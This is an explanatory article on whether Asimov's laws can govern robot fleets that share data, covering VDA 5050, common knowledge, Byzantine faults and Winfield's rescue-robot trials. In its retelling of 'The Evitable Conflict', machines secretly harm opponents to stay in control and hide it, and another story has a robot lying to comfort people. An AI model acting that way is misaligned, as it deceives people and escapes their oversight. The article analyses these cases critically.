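# Asimov's laws and other fixed ethical rules for robots that share information

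## What are Asimov's laws, and what is a networked robot?

Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics are rules that the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave to the robots in his stories. He worked them out with his editor, John W. Campbell, in 1940, and all three first appeared together in his 1942 short story "Runaround". In the stories, manufacturers build the laws into every robot's brain, and a robot cannot knowingly break them. No real robot works this way. The laws are still the best-known attempt to state in a few sentences how a machine should behave around people, which makes them a good test of whether fixed rules can work for many machines that constantly share information.

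Slightly shortened, they run:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, and it may not "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".
2. It must carry out any order from a human being, unless the order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second Law.

The second half of the First Law, called the inaction clause, forbids a robot to let a person come to harm by doing nothing. It requires far more than the first half, which a switched-off robot obeys because it injures nobody. To obey the inaction clause, a robot has to watch for danger and step in.

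The exceptions turn the list into a strict ranking. A robot must refuse to hit someone, however many people order it to. It must also let itself be dismantled if a person orders it, since obedience ranks above self-protection. In the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), Asimov added the Zeroth Law above the others, which repeats the First Law with "humanity" in place of "a human being". The First Law then had an exception too, so a robot could hurt one person if it concluded that protecting humanity required it.

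That addition made the laws much harder to apply, according to Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a two-part article that treats the stories as thought experiments about an engineering design. Predicting what will happen to humanity is far harder than predicting what will happen to one person, which is already difficult. Clarke also found that the ranking of the laws is less strict in the stories than in the laws as written. In "Runaround", a robot with an unusually strong drive to protect itself gets a weakly worded order to approach something dangerous. The drive and the order balance at a certain distance from the danger, where the robot walks in circles. Clarke concluded that any machine under such laws needs a way to recognise a deadlock and break it, if necessary by choosing at random.

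Asimov wanted this sort of trouble, because robots that followed the laws smoothly would have given him no plots. He was pleased to find "just enough ambiguity in the Three Laws to provide the conflicts and uncertainties" for new stories. So it is a little odd that engineers took to the laws. Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot in 1958, traced his fascination with robots to reading Asimov, and later had him write the foreword to a robotics manual. Villa, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Internet of Robotic Things*, a survey of robots that use internet services, list all three laws at the start of their discussion of robot ethics. They then add that the technology cannot keep people from harm by itself, and that manufacturers, users and governments must also act.

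The laws are appealing partly because their ranking matches what people want from any tool, as Asimov later remarked. A tool should first be safe, then do its job, then be durable. The laws work well enough as shorthand for those priorities, but problems arise when someone tries to program them.

### Applying the First Law to one robot

Suppose a wheeled robot is carrying crates down a warehouse aisle while a woman walks towards it. The First Law has no effect until the robot's control program classifies her as a person. Somebody must define "person" for the program, and Clarke points out that a definition based on, say, height or voice can leave people out. A program that expects upright adults might not classify her as a person when she kneels to pick up a label. The robot would then drive on without breaking the law as programmed, because its data would show no human being in the aisle.

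The program also needs a definition of harm. A collision at speed obviously counts, and a brushed sleeve or a bad fright might. Clarke notes that Asimov's robots had to consider psychological injury, and that one mind-reading robot told people what they hoped to hear because the truth would hurt them. A warehouse designer would presumably settle for something measurable, such as the force of contact, and accept a much narrower definition of harm than Asimov's.

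The program must also predict injuries, because the robot has to act before they happen. It must estimate where the woman and the robot will be in two seconds, and what the crates will do if the robot brakes hard. These estimates are probabilities, and the law includes no rule for weighing a likely bruise against an unlikely broken leg.

Finally, the program has to choose whether the robot keeps going, slows down, stops or swerves, and every option carries some risk. Clarke found the same problem throughout Asimov's stories. In "Robbie", the earliest, a robot snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. Read literally, the First Law forbids both what Robbie did and leaving her there. Choosing also takes time, and the robot keeps rolling while the program compares options.

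Clarke concludes that no set of laws can work alone. The laws have to be part of a system that collects data, analyses them and acts, and they fail if any of those parts is poor. His conclusion does not require all the parts to be in one machine.

### How robots are connected

The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Networked Robots* page defines a "networked robot" as any robotic device connected to a communications network. This includes robots that a person steers from a distance, which were the field's original interest (Isler, Sadler and colleagues, in *Networked Robots [TC Spotlight]*). Autonomous networked robots raise a new problem for Asimov's laws. Networked robots in this narrower sense exchange data while they work, either directly or through a central computer, so each can respond to things its own sensors cannot detect.

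In one arrangement, a central program called a fleet manager assigns tasks, routes and priorities to a group of robots. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), usually known as VDA 5050, specifies how the fleet manager and the robots divide the work. The German car industry's association wrote it with the machine builders' association so that robots from different makers could work under one fleet manager. The fleet manager gives orders, calculates routes for robots that follow fixed lines, clears blockages and sends robots to charge. Each robot works out its own position, drives, carries out its tasks and reports back.

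An order under VDA 5050 lists points and the stretches between them. The fleet manager can release a route piece by piece, and the robot drives no further than the last released point. Before entering certain zones, the robot must request permission and wait. If no answer comes in time, it must behave as though it had no permission. Version 3.0, which VDA (2026) announced in April, is the first to account for robots that plan their own paths, and it requires them to report those paths to the fleet manager.

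A central computer does not necessarily have complete data about the floor. *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) describes a real warehouse demonstrator in which the server sends actions to each robot and receives a report when the robot has finished them, but receives no information about where the robots are. If a robot's bumper hits something, the robot pauses for five seconds and then continues. A server like this can keep robots in the right sequence, but it could not apply the First Law to a woman in the aisle because it has no data about the aisle.

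Robots can also exchange data directly. *Networked, Cloud and Fog Robotics* contrasts robots that depend on central servers with swarm robots, which coordinate only with their neighbours. In the warehouse example in *A Novel Indicator for Quantifying and Minimizing Information Utility Loss* (2025), each robot merges data from the others into its own map. Direct exchange looks more attractive as fleets grow. *Connected Robotics* (2025), a position paper from the European robotics association euRobotics, warns that conventional central control adds overhead and delay when there are thousands of robots.

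Either arrangement can support a shared world model, the common record of positions, plans and hazards that networked robots build from their combined observations. A record kept on one server has a single version, though it may be out of date. If every robot keeps its own copy, however, two robots side by side can hold different versions and have no immediate way to detect the difference.

### What robots share

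Positions and plans are the easiest things for robots to share. Under VDA 5050, a robot that plans its own path reports the route ahead as a series of waypoints with an estimated time of arrival at each. Another program can then check whether two robots will reach the same crossing at the same time.

The inaction clause depends on observations of people and hazards. A robot that is told of a man on a ladder around the corner could slow down before its own sensors detect him. But such a report has all the difficulties of the previous example, because the sending robot has already decided what counts as a person and what counts as a danger, and the receiving robot relies on that decision. Such sharing is also not automatic. VDA 5050 lists the events after which a robot must send a state message. These include a new order, a changed load, an error and a change in the robot's safety state, but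 not the sighting of a person. A robot may attach free-form information to the message, but the specification bars the fleet manager from using it for anything except display and debugging.

Robots can share learned behaviour too. Villa and colleagues describe robots that get trained models from a remote data centre instead of learning everything themselves. In their disaster-response example, mobile robots collect data, a remote network trains a model on it, and the operators test the model before loading it into the robots. The data centre can store a different model for each kind of terrain. A learned model may stay in use for months, much longer than a position report, which is out of date within a second. Every robot that receives the model also gets the same learned behaviour, so if the model fails to detect kneeling people, presumably all the robots will too.

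### How old the information is

Networked robots send each other updates at intervals. Updates take time to arrive, and some never do, so no real network instantly gives every robot what the others detect.

The update rate is how often a robot sends. Message age is the time between an observation by one robot and its use by another, including the time taken by the camera, the processing, the wait for the next update and the radio link. In *Teleoperating Mobile Robots via VDA 5050*, Wagner, Toenning and colleagues (2026) measured one part of message age, the time messages took to arrive over a 5G link. Their simulated warehouse robot sent its position ten times a second, and the messages took about 20 milliseconds on average and 40 at most. With updates 100 milliseconds apart, the newest position can therefore be about 140 milliseconds old just before the next one arrives. Someone walking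 at 1.4 metres per second covers 20 centimetres in that time, and a robot moving at 2 metres per second covers 28.

That error is small, but the simulation had only one robot and a virtual radio link with no congestion, and it covered only the trip from the robot to the network. Before a second robot can use the observation, the central computer has to process it and send it back out. Sensors also add delay. Wagner and colleagues cite an analysis of remotely driven forklifts in which capturing the image caused about 60% of the lag between camera and screen. According to euRobotics, Wi-Fi is less predictable than the simulated link. Villa and colleagues report that several robots streaming laser scans over Wi-Fi at once can bring the network down.

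In VDA 5050, fast position messages are optional, and whoever installs the system sets their rate. Robots must send a state message when one of the listed events occurs, and otherwise at least every 30 seconds, so a fully compliant robot can go that long without sending a message.

Designers know that messages go missing. VDA requires only "best effort" delivery for orders and state messages, which means the messaging protocol sends each message once and doesn't wait for confirmation. Each message carries a time stamp and a sequence number, so the receiver can tell how old it is (if the clocks agree) and whether any messages are missing. A robot that loses its connection keeps its order, drives to the last point it was cleared to reach and stops there. Wagner and colleagues note that a delay of around 50 milliseconds in clearing the next stretch of path can make a robot brake, which is safe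 but slows traffic.

Other designs try to keep robots working during gaps in communication. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (2026) reports simulated teams of 40 to 100 robots with a 20% chance of communication loss. The control program predicts the missing information, and a separate safety filter checks each movement before the robot makes it. The simulations produced no collisions, and the filter changed fewer than 8% of the proposed movements. It is not yet known whether this would work in a real warehouse with people in it, and the paper lists larger and more realistic environments as future work.

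How quickly a report goes out of date depends on what it describes. A report of a running child is nearly useless after two seconds, while a report of a parked pallet is probably still right after ten minutes. Engineers usually measure only freshness, as "age of information", so *A Novel Indicator for Quantifying and Minimizing Information Utility Loss* proposes also measuring how useful an update is to the robots that receive it.

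### What the laws leave open for a group

As Clarke points out, Asimov's laws suit a world with one robot, or one in which robots have little to do with each other, and fail to address the management of large numbers of robots. He sketched additional laws to fix this. A robot would also obey a robot set over it, with human orders taking priority, and would protect that robot ahead of itself. Further laws would require every robot to do the job its makers programmed it for and forbid it to help build robots that lack the laws. Clarke thought the result was a poor engineering specification. Each addition brought back the old problems of wording and judgement, and the chain of command created a new one, because somebody has to be able to overrule the robot at the top.

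His repair deals with who commands whom. Clarke did not analyse how the laws apply to a fleet that shares data, so the difficulties that follow are inferences from the laws' wording. The First Law refers to "a robot". If five robots receive the same report of a shelf about to fall on someone, the inaction clause applies to all five, and five robots converging on one person may be worse than none. If two robots swerve to avoid the same person, the laws do not settle which robot gives way to the other. A character in Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun*, whom Clarke cites, complains that the First Law covers only harm that a robot knows about. The wording leaves open whether a robot knows of a danger when its only evidence is a message two seconds old. It is also unclear whether the laws apply to the fleet manager, which decides where every robot goes but has no body and injures nobody directly.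 Three robots that each stop for a pedestrian can together block the only way out of the aisle.

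## What does sharing information fix in the laws, and what does it leave open?

In *The Naked Sun* (1957), the detective Elijah Baley investigates a murder on Solaria, a planet where robots do all the work. He accuses roboticists of leaving the words "to its knowledge" out of the First Law. A robot can avoid only the harm it knows about, so a clever criminal can divide a murder among several robots, giving each a task that looks innocent.

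Clarke describes a simple case from Asimov's fiction. Someone tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk, then tells another robot to serve the milk to a guest, and the guest dies. Step by step, and with some details filled in, the argument runs:

1. A robot can apply the First Law only to the facts it has.
2. The first robot has data about the chemical in the glass but none about anyone drinking it. People mix chemicals for all sorts of reasons, so the order doesn't appear to conflict with the First Law.
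3. The second robot has data about the guest, who will drink the milk, but none about the chemical. Its order looks harmless too.
4. The Second Law therefore obliges both robots to obey.
5. The guest dies, although neither robot knowingly injured anyone or knowingly let anyone come to harm. Only the murderer had both facts.

Step 4 is the most troubling because Asimov's laws don't let a robot refuse an order just because it seems odd, so the murderer can count on both robots to obey. Two robots can also cause harm together by accident. If a cleaning robot leaves a floor wet and a guide robot then leads a visitor across it, neither has enough information to predict the fall.

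The obvious repair is to let the robots share what they know. If both write to a shared world model, it will have one entry for the chemical in glass 12 and another showing that the glass is on its way to the guest. A robot that combined the two entries could predict the poisoning, and the inaction clause would require it to step in.

However, having both entries in the record protects the guest only if some program connects them before the guest drinks. The program has to work out that both refer to the same glass, look up what the chemical does to people, and infer that guests drink what robots serve them. Warehouse software is not built to do this. Under VDA 5050, for example, a robot's free-form note about solvent in a drum could not change where the fleet manager sends the drum.

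Pooling information also covers only the robots that take part. The murderer could give one of the steps to a robot from another company or stir in the chemical himself. In the novel, Solaria's robots already have a planet-wide communication network, which makes the detective's job harder because the criminal could be giving orders from anywhere.

Baley also imagines a worse case: a warship with a robot brain that assumes all other ships are uncrewed. The ship could kill thousands of people without knowingly harming anyone. A single message that the other ships had crews would make the First Law apply again, so anyone building such a warship would presumably make it ignore such messages.

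### Asimov's stories about robots in groups

Asimov also wrote about coordinated machines, and in two of those stories the machines share plenty of information. "Catch That Rabbit" (1944) is about a mining robot called Dave, which directs six smaller robots like fingers. The six work independently until something unexpected happens. Dave then has to control them all at once, which overloads its brain, and the whole team stops mining and starts marching in formation. Two engineers trapped by a cave-in cure the fault by shooting one of the six. Dave can control the remaining five, so it follows the First Law again.

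Dave's group has no split-task loophole, because one brain gives all the orders. But that brain fails in an emergency, when the group most needs it. The euRobotics warning about central control of thousands of robots concerns a less dramatic version of the same problem.

In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four giant computers, the Machines, run the economies of the world's four regions. They begin to make small errors that damage members of a movement that opposes them. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin concludes that the errors are deliberate. The Machines have extended the First Law to humanity as a whole and decided that humanity needs them, so they do slight harm to a few people to stay in charge. They keep this secret because people would resent it.

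The murderer in the milk case knows how the tasks fit together, while his robots know only fragments of the plan. In "The Evitable Conflict", the Machines understand how a series of odd losses fit together, and each official sees only a few of them. To detect every split task, a fleet would need to monitor nearly everything its members do and everything people ask of them. People would then have to trust whatever the fleet inferred, unless they had some way to check it.

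### What a group can know

The milk example depends on the difference between what each robot knows and what the two know together. Halpern and Moses (1990) defined exact terms for this difference in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*.

They first define knowledge for a single processor, which here can be a robot. Its history consists of the information it started with and everything it has observed or received since. The robot knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation that would have given the robot the same history. The robot that adds the chemical doesn't know that the guest is in danger, because its history would be the same if someone were about to pour the glass down the sink. Knowledge in this sense is always true, so a wrong entry in a robot's map is a false belief.

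For a group, Halpern and Moses rank several states of knowledge from weakest to strongest:

- The group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything that each member knows would know it. The two robots with the milk have distributed knowledge of the poisoning.
- At least one member knows the fact.
- Every member knows it.
- Every member knows that every member knows it, and so on, for some fixed number of repetitions.
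- The fact is common knowledge if the repetitions go on without end. With E standing for "everyone in the group knows that", common knowledge of a fact *p* means that E*p*, EE*p*, EEE*p* and so on are all true.

Halpern and Moses use the term "fact discovery" for moving a fact from distributed knowledge to a state in which some member of the group knows it. Their example is a program that detects deadlock in a network, and closing the split-task loophole is the same kind of job. Under their definition, though, a robot knows everything that follows from its history, even if it hasn't worked it out. A robot with both entries about the glass therefore counts as knowing of the poisoning at once, although a real robot would still have to infer it.

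The muddy children puzzle shows why the higher levels matter. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father tells them that at least one of them is muddy. He then asks repeatedly whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy.

Both say no the first time. Alice then reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and both say yes the second time. Without the father's announcement, they would have said no every time, even though each could already see that at least one child was muddy. All Alice learned from the announcement was that Bob knew this too.

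Halpern and Moses point out that the father's announcement in the muddy children puzzle would not have helped if he had told each child privately. A fleet manager that sends a warning to forty robots one by one is in much the same position. After the last delivery, every robot has the warning, but none has evidence that the others do.

All these levels become the same if several processors share a single memory and their knowledge depends only on what is in it, because anything one of them knows is then common knowledge. But robots that share a world model read it over a radio link, and each works from whatever version last reached it. They therefore have separate memories with similar contents, and Halpern and Moses found that the levels are all different for separate memories.

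### The coordinated attack problem

Some tasks need common knowledge. The standard example is a problem the computer scientist Jim Gray formulated in 1978. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together but lose if only one attacks, so neither will attack unless he is sure the other will. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy might capture the messenger.

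General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A can't tell that it arrived, so he won't attack until he gets a reply. B replies, but he can't tell whether his reply arrived, and he realises that A won't attack without it, so he needs A to confirm it. The sender of every further message has the same doubt.

Halpern and Moses give a short proof that no number of messages is enough. If some plan works, the sender of its last message attacks without finding out whether it arrived. The generals always attack together, so the other general must attack whether he gets it or not. The plan therefore works without that message. By the same argument it works without the message before, and so on down to no messages at all. But with no messages B has never heard of the attack, so there can be no such plan.

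Two robots holding a large pane of glass between them face the generals' problem if they must start lowering it at the same moment and can coordinate only by radio.

Halpern and Moses proved that for any plan to work, the attack must be common knowledge when the generals attack. A message adds at most one level of "he knows that I know", but reaching common knowledge would, as *Common knowledge revisited* puts it, require each participant to learn an infinite collection of new facts. When messages can always fail to arrive, nothing becomes common knowledge that would not have become so if none had arrived. The only plan certain never to send one general in alone is therefore one under which nobody ever attacks.

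This holds even if every message gets through, because the generals must allow for the possibility that one was lost. It also holds if every message is certain to arrive eventually, but with no limit on the delay.

A limit on the delay is not quite enough either. Halpern and Moses imagine two processors, R2 and D2, on a link where a message arrives either instantly or after a fixed delay. If that delay is 40 milliseconds, the longest that Wagner and colleagues measured on their simulated 5G link, R2 must wait that long after sending a message to be sure that D2 has it. The message has no time stamp, so D2 can't tell whether it was instant or slow, and has to allow for R2 having sent it only just now and still being unsure. Each further round of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another 40 milliseconds. Common knowledge needs infinitely many rounds, so R2 and D2 never reach it.

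The problem comes from uncertainty about the delay, so it would disappear if every message took exactly 40 milliseconds. A shared clock also solves it. If R2 writes the sending time into the message and both processors read the same clock, the message becomes common knowledge 40 milliseconds after R2 sends it. VDA 5050 messages already carry time stamps, but real clocks drift apart slightly and Wi-Fi has no guaranteed maximum delay. Halpern and Moses concluded that, strictly speaking, neither practical networks nor people talking to each other can create common knowledge.

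People still carry pianos downstairs by accepting a small risk of bad timing. Robots can do the same, but the size of the risk depends heavily on why messages go missing. If each message independently has a 20% chance of getting lost, a robot that sends "lower at noon" five times will fail to reach its partner about once in 3,000 attempts. That is acceptable when bad timing does little harm, as in a parade, but two robots that lower a hundred panes a day would break about one a month.

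The risk is much greater if somebody is blocking messages on purpose. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) examines the best-known method for that case, which George Varghese and Nancy Lynch invented. The robots exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds, R. One robot picks a secret random number from 1 to R and includes it in its messages. Each robot counts how many levels of "everyone knows" it has reached about the others' readiness, and at the end it acts if its count is at least the secret number. Any two robots' counts differ by at most one, so the robots disagree only if the secret number equals the higher count, and the chance of that is at most 1/R.

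Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved that no method can do better against an opponent who can block any message but can't read the secret number. Cutting the risk to one in a thousand therefore takes a thousand rounds. At ten messages a second, that takes 100 seconds, which is a long delay for robots holding a pane of glass.

### Which tasks can manage with less

According to *A computer scientist looks at game theory*, the generals fail because their task requires common knowledge and their channel can't create it. Engineers can improve the channel only so much, so it makes sense to look at the task.

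A task requires common knowledge when several robots must act at the same moment and one starting alone would do damage. Joint lifting is the clearest case, but robots have an advantage there over the generals in the coordinated attack problem. Two robots holding the same pane of glass can each measure the load and stop if the other end doesn't move, so the pane carries information between them.

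Most of what a fleet does doesn't require every robot to know what the others know. A robot needs only its own sensors to stop for a person directly ahead. To detect and respond to a split task or a traffic jam, the fleet needs one member that has the pooled facts and can give orders. A new speed limit has to reach every robot, but they don't have to know that the others have received it, as long as none of them relies on the others being slow.

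Robots can take turns safely even when messages get lost, provided that the default is chosen well. Under VDA 5050, for example, a robot that gets no answer has no permission to enter a zone. If the fleet manager grants permission and the grant gets lost, the robot waits outside an empty zone, which wastes time but hurts nobody. If the robot leaves the zone and its report gets lost, a well-designed fleet manager would go on treating the zone as occupied, and other robots would wait. The fleet manager never needs confirmation that the robot received permission. Lost messages cause delays instead of collisions, although a fleet in which every robot waits can also be dangerous.

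The generals can't use this trick because they have no safe default once one of them has committed himself. A robot halfway through a joint lift has no safe default either, so a designer would want to keep such moments few and short.

Halpern and Moses note that a group can have common knowledge without any messages if its members start out with it, as licensed drivers do with the meaning of a red light. A fixed rule that the manufacturer installs in every robot has the same advantage. If all the robots in a building stop for people, and their makers designed them on that assumption, each robot can plan around the others' stopping without asking them. Asimov's laws would work this way, since in the stories every robot has them.

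Common knowledge of a rule lasts only while the rule stays the same everywhere. During a software update, some robots follow the old rule and some the new one, and no series of messages can make the change common knowledge. The practical answer is to set a future time for the new rule to start, collect confirmations, and keep any robot that has not confirmed switched off until it does. This still doesn't produce common knowledge in the strict sense, but it prevents a robot with the old rule from driving among the others.

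Databases also have an interval, which Halpern and Moses call a "window of vulnerability," when some sites have recorded a transaction and others have not, so their histories disagree. This usually does no harm in a database, but robots keep moving during the interval, and two of them can reach a crossing with different records of which goes first.

### One wrong reading, many copies

The discussion so far has assumed that every message is true. Halpern and Moses define knowledge so that only true statements can be known, but the shared world model contains whatever the robots' sensors and programs reported, true or not.

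Suppose a robot's scanner fails to detect a man crouching beside a rack, and the robot reports the aisle as clear. Robots without data connections would each have scanned the aisle themselves, and most would probably have detected him. If the robots share a record, this rare error can spread to every robot in the building within a second.

The record can also make the error look better supported than it is. Suppose robots 4 and 5 copy the report into their own maps and send those maps to robot 6. Robot 6 now has three reports of a clear aisle, apparently from three robots. If all three had looked, and each independently missed the man one time in a hundred, all three would miss him one time in a million. But only one robot looked, so the chance is still one in a hundred, ten thousand times higher than robot 6 would calculate.

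Part of the solution is to label each observation with the time and the robot that made it, and to count it only once, so that robots don't mistake one observation for three. This doesn't help when three robots each make their own observation and are all wrong for the same reason, such as a flaw in the trained model they share.

Asimov's story "The Machine That Won the War" (1961) describes this sort of decay. A giant computer directs a war using data that enemy action has made scarce and unreliable, and it processes them badly because there are too few skilled staff. As Clarke recounts, each of the managers responsible knows about the problem in his own department, hides it from the others to protect morale, and secretly adjusts the figures by intuition. The corrections are all well meant, but nobody can trace the result. Fortunately, the director in charge has never relied much on the machine.

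A related mistake is to settle disagreements in the shared record by majority vote. Nine robots might report no one behind a rack because they are on the wrong side of it, while the one robot that can see behind it reports a man there. A robot that cannot observe a place should report that it has no data about the place, not that the place is empty. If software treats these two reports as the same, the nine robots can outvote the only one that can see the man.

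### Faulty and hostile robots

A broken sensor usually gives everyone the same wrong reading. A worse fault occurs when a robot with corrupted software, or one under an attacker's control, sends different messages to different robots. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease.

The task is for one robot to send an order to the rest. All the healthy robots must follow the same order, and if the sender is healthy, that order must be the one it sent. If the robots cannot sign their messages, this is possible only when the group has at least 3f + 1 members, where f is the number of faulty robots. A group therefore needs at least ten robots to tolerate three faulty ones.

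The smallest impossible case has three robots, one of them faulty. Robot A sends an order to B and C, which then tell each other what they received. Suppose B gets "go" from A, while C reports that A sent it "stop". Either A is healthy and C is misreporting the order, in which case B must go, or A is faulty and sent two different orders. B receives the same messages either way, so it must go in both cases. If A is the faulty one, C has received "stop" from A and a report of "go" from B. By the same reasoning C must stop, so the two healthy robots do different things.

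The result for larger groups follows from this case. For example, if nine robots could tolerate three faulty members, then three computers could each simulate three of the robots and tolerate one faulty computer, which is impossible.

Roughly speaking, ten robots are enough because a robot can still get a healthy majority when three answers never come. It must then decide from seven answers, and even if three of those come from faulty robots, the other four come from healthy ones. In a group of nine, it would have to decide from six answers, and healthy and faulty robots could be split three against three.

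If robots sign their messages with digital signatures that nobody can forge, the healthy ones can agree however many of the others are faulty, as long as their messages reach each other in time. When A signs its orders, C can pass the signed "stop" on to B, which then has two conflicting orders with A's signature on both. This proves that A is faulty. Signing is therefore an attractive precaution for a fleet, but it fails if an attacker steals a robot's signing key.

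Even when enough robots are healthy, the guarantee covers only agreement. Healthy robots can still agree on something false, such as that an aisle is empty when none of them can observe it properly. The guarantee also assumes that messages between healthy robots arrive within a known time, so it does not solve the coordinated attack problem. Agreement also does not physically stop a robot, so if seven healthy robots agree that the other three should halt, those three can keep driving.

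The bound is a particular problem for warnings. If up to three robots may be faulty, a robot needs matching reports from four before it can be sure that at least one of them is healthy. But the man behind the rack may be visible to only one robot. A fleet that waits for four reports will ignore him, while a fleet that acts on any single report lets one hostile robot stop all the others. When a person is in danger, acting on a single report seems better to me, although needless stops would cost the warehouse money.

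 Stopping costs time, and ignoring the report could cost the man his life.

The number of faulty robots also has to stay below the limit, which is hard to ensure when all the robots run the same software. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up function of several walking robots made by Unitree, a Chinese company. The flaw could give an attacker within radio range full control of a robot. According to the two researchers, that robot could then find others nearby and take them over without further human help. If ten identical robots have such a flaw, an attacker who can control one can probably control all ten, and a method that tolerates three faulty robots would then not protect the group.

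In 2023, Volker Strobel, Alexandre Pacheco and Marco Dorigo tried to limit the influence of bad members instead of counting them. Each robot in their swarm holds a limited supply of digital tokens. It spends tokens to contribute information and earns them back if the information proves useful to the group, so a robot that keeps sending bad data runs out and loses its influence. This works better for many small measurements of the same thing than for rare warnings, because a robot may have only one chance to report the man behind the rack, and the others may have no way to confirm the report.

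### Treating messages as advice

The usual remedy is for each robot to treat network data as advice and make a final check with its own sensors before it moves. A message can make the robot slow down, stop or take another route, but it can't make the robot drive into a space that its own sensors show to be occupied, or go faster than those sensors can safely support. Near people, the robot normally uses safety-rated sensors for this final check.

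A last check with the robot's own sensors deals with the most dangerous errors. If the shared record wrongly lists an aisle as clear, a robot that enters it can still detect a man crouching there and stop. An attacker who forges messages can send the robot to the wrong place, but can't easily make it run someone over. The protection is weaker if the attacker controls the robot itself, so the last check should run on separate hardware that can't be reprogrammed over the network.

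Under the advice rule, robots lose much of the expected benefit of sharing information. Suppose a robot is approaching a blind corner and a camera on the far side shows no one there. If the robot relied on the camera, it could take the corner at full speed. Under the rule, it has to slow down until it can stop within the stretch of floor that its own sensors cover. It has to do this at every blind corner, even though the camera is nearly always right. Shared data can still save time earlier, when the robot chooses a route with fewer corners or fewer people.

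False warnings remain a problem too, because the rule lets any message make a robot more cautious. A broken sensor or a hostile robot can stop traffic by reporting people who aren't there. The fleet could ignore a robot after several false alarms, but it might then ignore a real one.

The rule also works only for dangers that a robot can detect itself. The robot that carries the poisoned milk has no sensor for poison. If another robot sends a warning about the glass, the carrier can't check it and has to choose between stopping and serving. Stopping is clearly better for a glass of milk, but a hospital robot warned about a patient's medicine has a harder choice, because the patient may come to harm without it.

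## Which robot should act when a person is in danger?

To obey the inaction clause, a robot has to predict who is about to get hurt and reach them in time. A group led by Alan Winfield at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory has built robots that attempt this, and its trials are probably the best evidence of how the clause works outside fiction. Each rescue trial had only one rescuer, so any conclusion about a fleet is an inference.

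### The consequence engine

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a small robot a consequence engine, which is a simulator inside its control system that predicts the outcome of each possible action. The engine starts from the current positions of the robot and everyone near it, simulates each action in turn, and records what happens to the robot and the others. The software then gives each outcome a danger score, and a short rule uses the scores to recommend an action to the robot's ordinary controller. The controller can drive the robot without the engine, but it doesn't predict consequences itself.

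In one example, a robot and a woman are both heading for a hole. Danger is scored from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with a slow collision scoring 4.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to woman | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | She falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into her before she reaches the hole |
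| Stand still | 0 | 10 | She falls into the hole |

Under the rule, if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action with the lowest danger score for the person. Here the woman's danger score is 4 if the robot turns right and 10 for each of the other three actions, so the robot turns right and bumps into her.

Read literally, the First Law forbids that bump, just as it forbids Robbie from knocking the breath out of the girl he saves. The rule avoids this problem by comparing scores. It also ignores the robot's own score whenever the person's scores differ, so the robot would accept a 10 for itself to lower the person's score from 5 to 4. That matches Asimov's ranking of the First Law over the Third. But the rule treats every prediction as certain, and because it was written for one person, it doesn't define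 which outcome is "least unsafe" when two people are in danger.

### One rescuer in the laboratory

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, wheeled robots about seven centimetres across. Robot A, named after Asimov, had the engine. Robot H was a proxy human, meaning it stood in for a person. H could avoid obstacles but had no data about the hole, a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software.

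Every half second, the engine simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible destinations for A. When H headed for the hole, A left its route and drove into H's path. In every run, H turned aside to avoid a collision, and A went on to its goal.

The researchers then added a second proxy human, H2, with H and H2 at equal distances from the hole. Robot A saved one proxy human in 16 of the 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14, according to Winfield's own account, *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014). It therefore saved at least one in about 58% of runs.

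Winfield writes that robot A had enough time to save one of them, and that the videos show it failed because it "dithers". The software steered A towards any robot in danger, and two robots in equal danger had about equal influence on it. A would set off towards one, then the engine would run again and steer it towards the other. By the time A had turned back, it was too late to save either.

Noise helped because it broke the tie. The robots never started in exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment, so in some runs the engine detected danger to one proxy human first, which gave A a head start of about half a second. Once A had saved one, it faced the same problem as in the earlier trial, and three times it still had time to save the other.

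A tie-break rule would presumably have prevented most of the failures. Winfield's team left it out on purpose, partly to test a balanced dilemma and partly because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should choose such a rule. That is reasonable for an experiment, but leaving the rule out of a working robot is also a choice, and without the rule, the robot in this experiment saved nobody in 14 of 33 runs.

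Better information would not have stopped the wavering, because A already had better data than most fleets could expect from a shared world model. An external camera system called Vicon tracked all the robots, so A did not use its own sensors to find H and H2. The researchers supplied the position of the hole, and the engine ran on a laptop connected to A by Wi-Fi.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, repeated the idea with two Nao humanoids and added orders from people. One of two marked places was dangerous. About once a second, the software estimated where the proxy human was going from the direction its head faced. It then simulated sending the rescuer to each marked place or to one of three points on the proxy human's path. It scored where each robot would end up by the formula

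*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25))),

where *d* is the distance from the danger in metres. The score is near 0 beside the danger and near 1 half a metre or more away. The proxy human counted as in danger if its score was 0.75 or less, which works out at about 36 centimetres. If nobody was in danger and nobody had given an order, the software added the two robots' scores together. Otherwise it used only the proxy human's score. It overruled the robot's current plan only if the best option beat the worst by more than 0.2.

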